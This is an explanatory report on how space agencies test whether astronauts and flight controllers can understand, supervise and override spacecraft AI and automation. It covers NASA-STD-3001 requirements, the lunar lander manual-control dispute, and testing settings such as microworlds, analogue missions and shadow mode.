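# Testing whether spaceflight crews and flight controllers can understand, supervise and override AI

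## What is tested, and why spaceflight makes it difficult

Spacecraft and mission control centres increasingly use software that diagnoses faults, plans activities or steers a vehicle, and some of that software is artificial intelligence (AI). A human operator, either an astronaut on board or a flight controller on the ground, remains responsible for the software, and space agencies count on the operator to step in when it goes wrong. Human-in-the-loop testing puts people at real or simulated controls to check whether they can do this.

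Tests need to show whether an operator will notice when the AI does the wrong thing, understand what is happening and stop it in time. An operator can fail at any of these steps. A flight controller may see a battery draining faster than planned and wrongly blame the sensor. An astronaut may diagnose a bad steering command correctly but reach for the hand controller ten seconds too late. A test team that records only whether the simulated spacecraft survived cannot tell these failures apart, so it will not know whether to change the display, the training or the software.

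### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

Engineers and managers use the phrase "human in the loop" for two things. In a human-in-the-loop test, a person operates the real or simulated system while a test team collects data. NASA (2026) describes one from Artemis II, its crewed flight around the Moon in April 2026. A little over three hours into the mission, the astronauts took manual control of their Orion spacecraft while controllers in Houston monitored it. On the fourth day, NASA reported, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew Orion manually for another 41 minutes in deep space and tried two thruster modes. These trials gave engineers data on how the spacecraft handles. They provide little evidence of whether a crew would catch an automation failure, because the astronauts took control at a scheduled time.

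The other meaning is an arrangement in routine use, in which a person approves what the software proposes before anything happens. Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, meant something like this when he spoke of keeping humans in the loop in TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*. He said that the agency's generative AI supports its experts, and that human judgement and validation remain essential. This arrangement still needs testing, because a planner who has approved forty correct schedules in a row may approve the forty-first without reading it closely, and only a test with people can show how often that happens.

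### Supervision, override and takeover

Supervision means watching a system that acts by itself and being able to stop or correct it. Orion's crew spend most of a flight in this role. Aerospace America noted before the launch that, unlike the Apollo capsules, Orion relies on autonomous systems for most of its piloting. In a guide to flying the spacecraft, NASA quoted the mission's commander, Reid Wiseman, as saying that Orion would mostly fly itself and that a crew member could take the controls if something went wrong.

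An override is any operator action that cancels, replaces or blocks an action of the AI, such as a veto, an abort or a changed target. It need not involve any flying. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which space debris threatens a spacecraft and the software calculates an avoidance manoeuvre that adds several months to the journey. A crew that rejects it and selects another trajectory has overridden the software. The software is working properly and has solved the problem it was given, but the crew must notice a consequence that its calculation left out.

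Takeover is the form of override in which the operator performs the task by hand; research papers often call it return to manual. For example, after the Russian cargo ship Progress 94 launched towards the International Space Station on 22 March 2026, one of the two antennas for its automated docking system failed to deploy. The day before docking, NASA announced that the ship would fly itself to a point 200 metres from the station and then switch to manual piloting, and that two cosmonauts had completed training on the remote-control panel. Sergey Kud-Sverchkov then steered the uncrewed ship to its port from inside the station, according to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026). The takeover succeeded, but the crew knew what had failed, had time to prepare, and knew at what distance they would take control. An operator who discovers at 50 metres that the automation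 is steering wrongly has none of these advantages.

Anderson asked members of NASA's astronaut office and its office of analogue astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on the ground, how much of this authority they want. Of the 123 people she invited, 27 began the survey and 25 finished it. Most were analogue astronauts, and about 30 per cent had flown in space. The questions covered four increasingly serious situations, from running life support and routine checks to a failed carbon dioxide scrubber and a hull puncture by a micrometeorite.

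No respondent preferred fully autonomous AI. The most popular role for AI was an assistant that executes commands under supervision, and nearly everyone wanted humans to be able to override it at all times. In one scenario, 92 per cent asked for a system at least 99 per cent free of errors, and 84 per cent wanted its decisions to be fully explainable. Respondents tolerated more risk of AI failure in scientific experiments than in life support, navigation or emergency response.

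The sample is small and self-selected. Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, but that formula assumes a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. The written comments also show less agreement than the totals. One respondent would accept an AI that could not explain every decision, provided that it had beaten human performance in trials. Another wrote that the answers depended on whether the AI could cause injury or permanent damage faster than a person could reasonably prevent it. That frames the matter better than a general preference for override, because an override protects nobody if the crew cannot use it in time. The survey measured what astronauts want, but only a test can show whether they could use the authority they ask for.

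### What AI does in spaceflight

Fault diagnosis has one of the longer test records. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed a NASA project that gave crews and controllers tools for jobs that large ground teams normally do. In one demonstration, astronauts on the space station managed a water quality analyser and a set of laptops on 22 occasions over seven months, using software that planned activities and looked for faults. Software and crew together achieved an 88 per cent success rate on the analyser, but this figure does not measure how often the software was wrong or how often an astronaut corrected it.

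The same project built a diagnosis system for Orion called the Advanced Caution and Warning System. It monitored about 2,500 telemetry items, covered roughly 3,500 ways components could fail, and ran on a laptop. Engineers tried it on data from Orion's first test flight, combined with simulated fault signatures. Flight controllers judged that, with adequate training, it would help them understand failures faster. Their opinion is useful evidence about the design, but a test of supervision would also have to give them a wrong diagnosis and check whether they rejected it.

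Newer uses rely more on machine learning. In December 2025, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, planned two drives of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which led the trial, describes it in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). In orbit, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues demonstrated a neural network that controls the orientation, or attitude, of a 4.2-kilogram satellite (*LeLaR*, 2025).

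Assistants that converse with or advise the crew form another group. One of them, the voice-controlled robot CIMON, reached the space station in 2018. Anderson notes that it depended on computers on the ground and a satellite link. That design would not work far from Earth. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) described a later assistant suited to deep space, which helps a crew diagnose and treat symptoms with no connection to doctors on Earth. Its developers, NASA's Johnson Space Center and the software company Red Hat, were testing it in June 2026. On the ground, TechTarget reported, NASA staff use generative AI to search technical documents, requirements and telemetry.

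### Learned AI and conventional automation

These systems include both conventional automation and learned AI, and the word "AI" is used for both. Conventional automation follows rules, equations or models that engineers wrote and can inspect. Orion's flight software is conventional automation, and so is much of what Frank calls AI, including the Orion diagnosis system, which works from a model of the spacecraft and its faults. Learned AI gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, and nobody writes the rule that connects an input to an output.

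The small satellite in the *LeLaR* experiment carried both a standard controller and a learned one. The standard controller calculates a turning force from how far the satellite points away from its target and how fast it is rotating, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. The learned controller passes 39 input values through a neural network that produces commands for three reaction wheels. An engineer can work through the standard controller's formula on paper, but has to test the network to find out how it responds to a new situation. Djebko and colleagues say the main weakness of neural networks is that they tend to do well within the range of conditions they were trained on and fail outside it.

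Failures look different to an operator when the controller is learned. The Progress antenna had visibly not unfolded, and its effect on docking was clear from the design. A learned controller can fail because a situation is unfamiliar, even when every component is working, and its commands may look normal for a while. A pilot who knows the rule a system follows can predict its next action and will be surprised when it does something else. With a learned system, the pilot has to predict from experience, most of which comes from days when everything worked.

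Findings about conventional automation may therefore not carry over to learned AI. Measurements of manual flying probably transfer reasonably well, since people take time to read a display and move a hand controller whatever software they are replacing. Results on how well people notice and understand errors are less likely to transfer, because they depend on how the errors appear. This matters because most of the evidence about space crews and controllers comes from studies of rule-based automation and simulated decision aids. Test results can also go out of date, because if an AI is updated or keeps learning after a test, the results describe only the earlier version. One of Anderson's respondents wanted developers to freeze an AI before flight so that the version on board stays identical to the one on the ground.

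### Four constraints

Spaceflight has few operators. Mission control divides the work among many specialists, with one controller watching the power system and another watching orientation. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, expect a deep-space crew of four to take over anomaly work that mission control has mostly done until now. Automation makes this feasible but gives each person more to supervise. In one of the station demonstrations that Frank describes, a single operator action started a procedure of 59 commands that monitored 236 data items and covered the responsibilities of three flight controllers. If that procedure goes wrong, one person has to recognise trouble in three specialities. The small number of operators also makes testing difficult. Anderson's target population was only 123 people, and a test team that needs dozens of astronauts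 for a clear statistical result will rarely get them.

Serious failures are also rare. An operator may watch an AI behave correctly for months before it makes an error that matters. A natural failure may take years to occur, so a test team has to introduce failures on purpose. Choosing them is difficult because the worst anomalies are those that the designers did not foresee. Wu and Vera, who summarised a NASA meeting of 59 specialists, concentrated on events that affect critical systems, have no rehearsed emergency response, and must be handled before help can come from Earth. They found that the intelligent tools available in 2019 could solve only problems similar to earlier ones. The tools have changed since then, but an operator is still most needed where past cases offer the least guidance.

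Landing and docking leave little time to override a wrong AI action. The time available runs from the first observable sign of the wrong action to the last moment when an override would still help. The intervention time runs from that sign to the completed override, and includes noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. An override works only if the intervention time is shorter than the time available. For example, a vehicle approaching a station at an assumed half a metre per second covers the last 200 metres in less than seven minutes. A steering error that first shows at 20 metres leaves at most 40 seconds, and less in practice because the vehicle needs some of that distance to brake. A lander on its final descent burns propellant continuously, which limits how long the crew can discuss what to do.

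Finally, signals arrive late or not at all. Wu and Vera put the one-way delay at 1.3 seconds for the Moon and 22 minutes for Mars at its greatest distance. Blackouts can also cut the link. Controllers on Earth see events only after they have happened, so anything urgent falls to the crew, which is already short of people. Because these constraints add to one another, testing them one at a time may give too favourable a picture.

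A test team has to set the pass marks first, because marks chosen after the results are in prove little. It then prepares the simulator, the participants and the failures it will introduce. Next it sets the time limit and gives the operator the other work that the mission would involve. During that work, the team measures how well the operator can understand, supervise and override the AI, and it repeats the measurements with communication delayed or cut off. Only then can the team judge whether the results are good enough for a mission to rely on the operator.

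## What the rules require and where they set pass marks

Most of the pass marks for an American crewed mission come from NASA-STD-3001, the agency's standard for designing spacecraft to suit their crews. Its second volume covers living conditions on board and human factors, meaning how well equipment and tasks suit human abilities. NASA (2026) approved the current text, Revision F, on 14 July 2026. It sets numerical limits for workload, manual flying and errors, but none for whether an operator understands an automated system, notices that it is wrong or stops it in time.

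NASA added the rules on automation in Revision D, in September 2023, so they are older than the approval date suggests. The change log lists no material changes since then to these rules or to the limits on human performance. The rules therefore predate the AI-planned rover drives of December 2025. They cover "automated or robotic systems" in general and do not treat learned AI separately.

Only sentences in the standard that contain "shall" are binding, and the explanation under each is guidance. A programme can adjust a requirement to suit its mission, or seek a waiver if it cannot comply, but it needs formal approval from NASA's health and medical authority. The standard binds contractors only through their contracts. The numerical limits apply to "crew interfaces", the displays and controls that astronauts use, so a team testing a new tool for flight controllers in Houston may have to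 borrow these limits or write its own.

### Testing during development

Requirement V2 3101 obliges every human spaceflight programme to run human-in-the-loop tests repeatedly during design and development, to find problems while they are still affordable to fix. Moving an abort button on a prototype takes an afternoon, but on a finished spacecraft it may require new wiring and training. The tests check for problems with workload, display design and situation awareness (knowing the state of the system, what it means and what will happen next). The programme reports the results, and how they changed the design, at each major design review.

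Two analyses help the team decide what to test. In a task analysis, engineers break a job into steps and work out what information a person needs for each. In a human error analysis, they consider what would happen if the operator skipped a step, chose the wrong action or acted at the wrong time. They start with errors that could end in catastrophe and use the results to choose scenarios for the final verification tests. Both analyses concentrate on what the operator has to do, so a team could complete them carefully without listing the ways the automation might mislead the operator, such as by giving a plausible diagnosis that identifies the wrong valve as faulty.

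### The numerical limits

| What the test measures | Pass mark in Revision F |
|---|---|
| Mental workload, normal task | Bedford rating of 3 or less |
| Mental workload, system degraded by a failure | Bedford rating of 6 or less |
| Manual flying as the main mode, or with automation failed or switched off | Cooper-Harper rating of 1 to 3 |
| Manual flying in other conditions | Cooper-Harper rating of 6 or better |
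| Errors that could lead to catastrophe | None |
| Other errors by one participant | At most 5% of the steps in a task |
| Participants making the same error at the same step | At most 10% |
| Satisfaction with the interface | Average of at least 85 out of 100 |
| Situation awareness | No number |
| Understanding why the automation acts as it does | No number |
| Noticing that the automation is wrong | No number |
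| Time taken to override the automation | No number |

Operators use the Bedford scale to rate their spare mental capacity from 1 to 10, where a low rating means plenty is left. The looser limit of 6 applies when a failure directly affects the task. An operator at 6 can give little attention to anything else. That limit is lenient for someone supervising AI, because a crew busy with one fault could easily miss a wrong recommendation about another.

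The workload limit is also only a maximum. NASA warns against too little workload as well as too much, but an astronaut who has watched a quiet display for three hours will probably report a very low rating and pass. NASA also warns that higher levels of automation can reduce errors and workload while weakening situation awareness and crew skills. A designer can therefore improve the workload score by automating more, while reducing situation awareness, which has no pass mark.

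The limits most relevant to takeover are those on handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly the vehicle by hand. Pilots rate handling qualities on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The limit relaxes to 6 when flight controls or displays have failed, but not when only the automation has failed, so a designer cannot treat manual flying as a crude emergency mode.

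Delays between a control input and the vehicle's response make flying harder. NASA's guidance associates good handling with delays below 100 milliseconds for urgent tasks and below 200 milliseconds for gentler ones. A good handling rating means that the vehicle responds well once the pilot has control, but it does not account for how long the pilot took to decide to take over.

The test team calculates each participant's error rate by dividing the number of wrong or unfinished steps by the total number of steps. In a 40-step procedure, a participant passes with two errors (5 per cent) but fails with three (7.5 per cent). The team also calculates the share of participants who made each error. With fewer than ten participants, one person's mistake exceeds the 10 per cent limit. After any error that could lead to catastrophe, the team must find the cause, correct it to NASA's satisfaction and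 repeat the test.

These limits count errors against the steps of a written procedure, each of which is a single instruction, such as "Check the tank pressure." Noticing without a prompt that the software has misread the pressure is usually not a step, so a participant could follow every instruction correctly, accept the software's wrong diagnosis and still score no errors. To prevent this, the test team has to make detection a separate task, with a time limit and a definition of failure.

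The satisfaction score comes from a questionnaire with eight statements, such as "I felt very confident using the system". Each answer earns between 0 and 4 points, and the team multiplies the total by 3.125 to get a score out of 100. A participant who mildly agrees with every favourable statement and mildly disagrees with every unfavourable one scores 75, so a pass at 85 requires stronger approval. But a high score is weak evidence of good supervision, since people may feel confident with a display that hides the AI's uncertainty.

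### What automated systems must provide

Fourteen requirements, numbered V2 10161 to V2 10174, cover automated and robotic systems. The first four concern information:

- **V2 10161:** The system must show its current state, health and configuration, and a projection of what will happen next, including any expected failure.
- **V2 10162:** It must notify the operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations.
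- **V2 10163:** It must record data on its operation and performance and make them available to crew and ground staff.
- **V2 10164:** It must make clear whether the person or the machine is responsible for an operation at a given time. NASA mentions earlier close calls in which an operator delayed a necessary action.

Another group of rules gives the operator authority over the system. The operator must be able to override it and shut it down safely (V2 10165), change its settings within safe limits (V2 10166), and choose from a range of control options (V2 10167). The operator must also be able to take control safely if the system fails or cannot handle a situation (V2 10168). Only a human may start an autonomous robotic system or restart it after an emergency stop (V2 10174).

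Three further rules apply to decision aids, which recommend actions or diagnoses. The operator decides when to use an aid and which strategy it should follow (V2 10169). The aid must explain its reasoning and the consequences of possible actions (V2 10170), and it must notify the operator when a problem is beyond its capability (V2 10171). The remaining two requirements cover safe fallback. If the system exceeds its safety threshold, it must protect itself or ask the operator to take control (V2 10172), and if the operator does not respond, it must remain safe (V2 10173). A surface rover can remain safe by stopping, but a lander close to the ground has to land or abort.

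An engineer can check many of these features without testing anyone, for example by looking at a display to confirm that a diagnosis comes with an explanation. It takes a test with people to find out whether an astronaut who reads the explanation can tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. NASA's guidance describes this understanding as necessary for an informed decision, but the binding requirement is only that the aid provide the explanation.

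The rule about notifying the operator of a limitation is particularly hard for learned AI to meet. A rule-based diagnosis system can report that a set of symptoms matches none of the faults it covers, but a neural network usually produces an answer whether or not the input resembles its training data. Its developers need a separate way to detect unfamiliar inputs, so the test team needs to know how often that detector misses one.

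Revision F requires a system to give operators the situation awareness their task needs and to help them regain it if they lose track of events. It lists established ways to measure situation awareness, including questions to the operator and self-ratings, but sets no passing score, so two teams using the same method could choose different pass marks.

### When there is too little time to override

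Under a NASA exemption, none of the fourteen requirements applies when the "time to effect", roughly the time available, is too short for a person to intervene successfully. Some such exemption is unavoidable, because an abort during a launch failure may have to begin before a person could read a warning.

Revision F does not define "too short" in seconds. One number could hardly fit both a slow leak and a landing, but a programme cannot apply the exemption sensibly without knowing how quickly people intervene. Suppose most astronauts need twelve seconds to diagnose and correct a steering error. Engineers who assume five seconds may rely on an override that comes too late, while those who assume thirty may leave out an override that could have worked.

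The requirement closest to a limit on intervention time is V2 10003, which says crews must be able to complete tasks accurately and within an "appropriate time limit". Each programme identifies its time-critical tasks through task analysis. A programme could include "recognise and cancel a wrong steering command" among them and require that a stated share of trained crew members finish within the time available, but none of the fourteen automation requirements obliges it to do so.

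### Human rating and manual control

Human rating is NASA's certification that a space system is fit to carry people. Its main rulebook is NPR 8705.2C, issued in 2017, and a companion standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, defines human rating for crewed deep-space systems. Under NPR 8705.2C, the crew must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude manually, except during the atmospheric part of a launch from Earth, when the loads on the vehicle can leave so little margin that manual control offers no benefit. Crews must also be able to override higher-level software, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

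Test teams can examine that proviso. An override can be dangerous if it leaves thrusters firing or disconnects a protection the pilot still needs, so a test should include the seconds after the switch as well as the switch itself.

Only some requirements in NASA-STD-3001 count towards human rating, and NASA lists the core ones in an overview titled *Applying Human Rating to the NASA-STD-3001*. They cover repeated testing, workload, situation awareness, error limits, handling qualities, override, takeover and explanations from decision aids. The satisfaction score is not on the list, which is reasonable because a display can irritate a crew without endangering it.

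The list also omits the requirements to complete tasks within a time limit and to notify operators of mode changes in safety-critical operations. Both still apply to a programme unless NASA agrees otherwise. These omissions are harder to defend than the others because an override has to come in time, and an operator who does not know which mode the system is in may not realise that an override is necessary.

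### Commercial flights outside NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches and re-entries in the United States, has far less detailed rules for crews. Part 460 of its commercial space regulations requires companies to account for human factors that could affect a crew's safety-critical work, including the layout of displays and controls. Crew members must train for emergencies and aborts. A company must test the vehicle's hardware and software together in flight before carrying passengers.

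Part 460 sets no limits for workload, handling qualities or how quickly a crew must respond to an automation failure. Its main purpose is to protect the public on the ground. Congress has restricted the FAA's power to regulate the safety of the people on board, and in 2024 it extended that restriction to January 2028. The FAA publishes recommended practices for occupant safety, but companies don't have to follow them. A private operator could therefore adopt NASA's limits, set stricter ones or run no comparable test of supervision.

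### The dispute over the lunar lander

NASA has hired two companies to build the landers that will take Artemis astronauts to the Moon's surface. SpaceX is developing a version of Starship, and Blue Origin is developing Blue Moon. On 10 March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published report IG-26-004 on the two contracts. Its auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether SpaceX's approach to landing meets the intent of NASA's manual control requirement.

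SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) describes that requirement as an option for both manual and autonomous control in every phase of flight. NASA tracks the disagreement as a risk, and the auditors reported "a worsening trend". They were particularly concerned about the critical design review, when a programme settles its detailed design. Without agreement by then, automation could become the only way to land, or engineers might have to make large changes late in development. The auditors thought schedule pressure would make SpaceX more likely to request a waiver.

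NASA has several reasons to insist on manual control. The audit, as quoted by ArcaMax, calls it a key element of the lander's human rating and part of an essential strategy for crew survival. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* warned that NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface after a catastrophic event. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026) notes that astronauts used manual control as a backup on every crewed Apollo landing.

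Lega Nerd reports that SpaceX wants to rely almost entirely on autonomous guidance. The disagreement over "intent" is partly about what counts as manual control. If a crew can choose a different landing site but the software still flies the vehicle there, they can override its choice of site but can't take over the flying. That would help if the original site turned out to be covered in boulders, but not if the guidance software misjudged the lander's speed, because the same software would fly to the new site. If a requirement doesn't specify which failures manual control has to cover, both sides can claim to meet it.

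NASA previously granted SpaceX a waiver from the manual control requirement for Crew Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. Crews evidently kept some manual control, since Lega Nerd reports that they can fly the capsule through its touchscreens. SpaceX also had years of experience with the cargo version of Dragon before it carried a crew. The company will have no comparable record with Starship on the Moon, and the auditors treated this as an important difference.

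Blue Origin has not had the same public disagreement with NASA, but SpacePolicyOnline reported that "key decisions" on manual control of its lander were still open. Moon Monday reports that the company and NASA have since set up a full-size model of the crew cabin for astronauts to try, and that they plan to develop it to simulate several mission phases. They could use it to test control arrangements before the design becomes difficult to change.

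The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers. NASA agreed, and also accepted a recommendation to update its analyses of how a crew might survive an emergency. Neither commitment resolves whether Starship's present design is acceptable. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* reported that NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about a requirement that the crew be able to override automated systems during descent.

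### The case for relying on automation

Good evidence supports SpaceX's preference. ArcaMax reports that Crew Dragon has made all its dockings with the station autonomously, and NASA OIG counted 12 crewed missions since the capsule's certification in 2020. Landing software is also much better than it was during Apollo. NASA's standard recommends automation for tasks in which people cannot respond quickly, precisely or consistently enough, and a landing may include several such tasks.

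Manual control also has risks. A pilot may misread a display and take over from software that was working correctly, or touch a control by accident. The Apollo landings are an imperfect guide to landing Starship, because skill at landing a much smaller vehicle may not carry over. SpacePolicyOnline gives Starship's height as 171 feet (about 52 metres), compared with 23 feet for the Apollo lander, and Starship's crew will sit near the top.

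Dragon's record is also limited because it comes from flights to a space station in low Earth orbit, where a capsule can often stop its approach and back away while people investigate, whereas a lander near the surface cannot wait. ArcaMax reports that manual control helped astronauts deal with trouble in flight on Boeing's Starliner capsule, a counterexample from the same commercial crew programme. Uncrewed demonstration landings will provide better evidence about the lunar landers' automation, but the vehicles will not weigh the same as the crewed versions, and the landings cannot show how well a crew would supervise the descent.

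Simulator tests could narrow the disagreement. Astronauts would fly repeated descents in which the guidance went wrong at different heights, and the test team would compare how long they took to intervene with the time available. If trained crews reliably saved the lander at 500 metres but not at 50, NASA would have grounds to require manual control early in the descent and rely on automation near the surface. If they failed even at 500 metres, a manual control requirement would offer less protection than NASA expects. The team would also need to run landings in which the automation worked and count how often the crew took over unnecessarily, because those errors matter too.

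## Choosing the simulator, the participants and the failures

Before running repeated lunar descents, or any other test of supervision, a test team has to decide where to run the test, who will operate the system and which failures to introduce. These choices determine how far the results apply to a real mission.

Possible settings range from a simple simulation on an office computer to a crewed flight. In more realistic settings, the team usually has less control over events and can run fewer repetitions with fewer participants. Most programmes therefore need more than one setting.

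### Microworlds

A microworld is a simplified computer simulation of a real system that researchers use for controlled experiments. The Cabin Air Management System (CAMS) is a microworld developed for the European Space Agency to study performance and mental stress in a spacecraft's closed cabin. The operator has to keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within narrow ranges. Software normally controls all four, and the operator manually takes over any it can no longer manage.

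*Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Yin and Wang, 2017) used a simplified version with seven graduate students in Shanghai. Each student trained for more than ten hours, then completed two sessions on consecutive days, each with six 15-minute blocks. The automation failed for one variable in the first block, three in the second, four in the third and fourth, three in the fifth and one in the sixth. The students corrected the cabin air by clicking on controls for the oxygen and nitrogen tanks, a carbon dioxide scrubber, a cooler and a heater. The variables affect one another (adding oxygen also raises the pressure, for example), so controlling four is more than four times the work of controlling one.

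The simulation recorded the variables every second, and the researchers scored performance in ten-second segments. One of their scores is the average share of time that the manually controlled variables stayed out of the error range:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / (n × T)

Here *n* is the number of variables under manual control, *p* is the number of seconds each one stayed out of the error range, and *T* is the length of the segment. If two variables stay out of the error range for all ten seconds and a third for only four, the score is 24/30, or 0.8. A falling score shows to within ten seconds when an operator began to lose control. The experiment's purpose was to estimate workload from brain and heart signals, so it did not examine whether people reject bad advice.

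To study that, researchers use versions of the task, often called AutoCAMS, that include an aid for diagnosing faults. A typical trial might run as follows:

1. The software keeps the cabin air in range while the operator watches and does a small extra job, such as writing down the carbon dioxide level every minute.
2. The simulation introduces a fault, and the oxygen reading starts to fall.
3. The aid raises an alarm, names a blocked oxygen valve as the cause and recommends a repair.
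4. The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or first open the tank levels and flow readings to check it.
5. The operator orders a repair and controls the oxygen by hand until it takes effect.

The aid is right in most trials, but the test team makes it name the wrong cause in a few. The simulation records every click, so when an operator accepts a wrong diagnosis, the team can tell whether the operator skipped the readings that contradicted it or opened them and drew the wrong conclusion. Better training in how to read the evidence might help an operator who misinterpreted the readings, but would do little for one who never opened them.

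A microworld can present the same fault at the same second to dozens of people, so it is good for comparing designs, for example by testing whether operators catch more wrong diagnoses with one display than with another. It is much less useful for predicting what share of wrong diagnoses an astronaut would catch. The CAMS microworld has four main variables, compared with about 2,500 telemetry items for Orion's diagnosis system, and participants' lives don't depend on the simulated air.

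### Desktop and cockpit simulators

A desktop simulator combines a realistic model of the vehicle with displays similar to those the crew or controllers will use. A cockpit simulator adds the seats, switches and hand controllers, and sometimes the view from the windows and the vehicle's motion. A team needs a cockpit simulator when the result depends on the physical layout. For example, an astronaut who can cancel a steering command with a mouse in two seconds may need five to find and press a guarded switch while wearing gloves.

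Tests of flight controllers need a different kind of realism, because a controller who suspects that the software has misdiagnosed a power fault may have to convince colleagues and the flight director before anyone sends a command. A test with one person at one console leaves out that conversation and will probably underestimate how long an intervention takes. A simulated control room includes it, but the test team needs a full shift of controllers for every run.

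Simulators let a team crash the vehicle safely and repeat the same descent with different failures. But they are expensive to build and run, and their model of the vehicle must remain accurate after an override, when the vehicle may be in a state the designers never planned for. They also make it hard to study complacency, because a session lasts only hours and participants who have trained in simulators before will expect something to break.

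### Analogue missions

An analogue mission simulates a space mission on the ground with a confined or isolated crew. NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston where four volunteers live and work for up to 45 days. They follow a mission schedule and talk to a simulated mission control, sometimes with a communication delay.

The long duration is most useful for testing supervision. Researchers could give the crew a diagnosis aid on the first day, let it work correctly for four weeks and introduce the first wrong diagnosis on day 29, when using the aid has become routine. They could also see how the crew divides responsibility, such as whether one person checks every diagnosis or all four assume that somebody else has.

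The main drawback of HERA is the small number of observations. Four missions provide 16 participants, but crew members influence one another. If one notices that the diagnosis is wrong and tells the others, the researchers have recorded one detection and cannot know what the other three would have done. Other experiments also use the crew's time, so the researchers cannot set the workload as freely as in a laboratory. HERA reproduces confinement and routine but not weightlessness or real danger, and its volunteers know they can leave in an emergency.

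### Testing the software on its way to orbit

Engineers need to know how a learned system behaves before they can test how well people supervise it. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, set out a sequence of tests for this. Most of the team works at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that does space research for the US government. The sequence has five stages:

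1. **Simulation:** the software controls a simulated spacecraft, first with textbook equations of motion and then with a more detailed model.
2. **Processor in the loop:** the software runs on the flight computer, and a simulator supplies the rest of the spacecraft.
3. **Hardware in the loop:** engineers connect real components, such as sensors, control electronics and reaction wheels.
4. **Robotic emulation:** robotic arms, drones or low-friction platforms physically copy the spacecraft's motion.
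5. **Flight:** the software controls a spacecraft in orbit.

At every stage, the software's decisions must change what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of feeding software pre-recorded data, which can show that the code runs but not where its decisions would lead. The same applies to tests with people. A controller watching a recording can show that they notice a fault, but not whether their correction would have worked, because the recording doesn't respond to it.

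The team applied the sequence to a neural network that chose where a small satellite in low Earth orbit should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, engineers ran thousands of simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The team skipped robotic emulation because the network did not have to interpret sensor data such as images. The team had not yet introduced faults into the hardware tests.

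In orbit, the satellite avoided the Sun and behaved much as it had in the ground tests. The engineers compared the two after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The match is therefore good evidence that their simulators were accurate for this satellite, but weaker evidence that they could have forecast the flight.

The framework also includes human-in-the-loop tests of workload, situation awareness and the transfer of control between people and software. Hobbs and colleagues advise starting these tests with early prototypes, but they report none for the satellite. Their results suggest that the network can point the satellite, but do not show whether a human controller could have noticed it pointing the wrong way.

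The flight would have made a good scenario for such a test. After about 1,250 seconds, the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement because it was turning to avoid the Sun. A separate monitoring program had begun predicting the drop in performance at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. A test team could show that prediction to controllers and see whether they worked out the reason for the turn or ordered the satellite back towards its target.

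Engineers outside spaceflight also have difficulty measuring how people and autonomous systems work together. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes its measures for this as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so a team testing a fault-diagnosis tool would need methods from another source.

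### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an AI runs on real flight data, but the spacecraft does not carry out its commands. The team compares those commands with what the flight controllers or the existing software did. This can reveal false alarms and disagreements that a simulator would miss, because real sensors drift and real faults are not scripted. The team can also add wrong commands on purpose and ask controllers to accept or reject them, as long as nobody can confuse the shadow display with the one used to fly the spacecraft.

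Shadow mode cannot show what the AI's mistakes would lead to. If the AI would have turned a spacecraft the wrong way, the next data it receives still come from a spacecraft that turned the right way, so the test never covers how it would handle the consequences. The operators also have nothing to override, and they may judge a command less carefully when they know it will have no effect.

The US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2026) used shadow mode in what appears to be the same satellite flight. The neural network controlled the satellite's orientation. The monitoring program and a set of runtime guards, software that blocks unsafe commands, ran in shadow mode, so engineers could see when these protections would have intervened, but the protections could not act. When a company or agency reports a test in shadow mode, it is worth asking which part of the system was in control.

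The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to run its autonomy software, Solo, first in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, an uncrewed spacecraft bound for a near-Earth asteroid, according to *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026). The company then wants to fly another mission, Autonomy-1, without sending the spacecraft any commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket.

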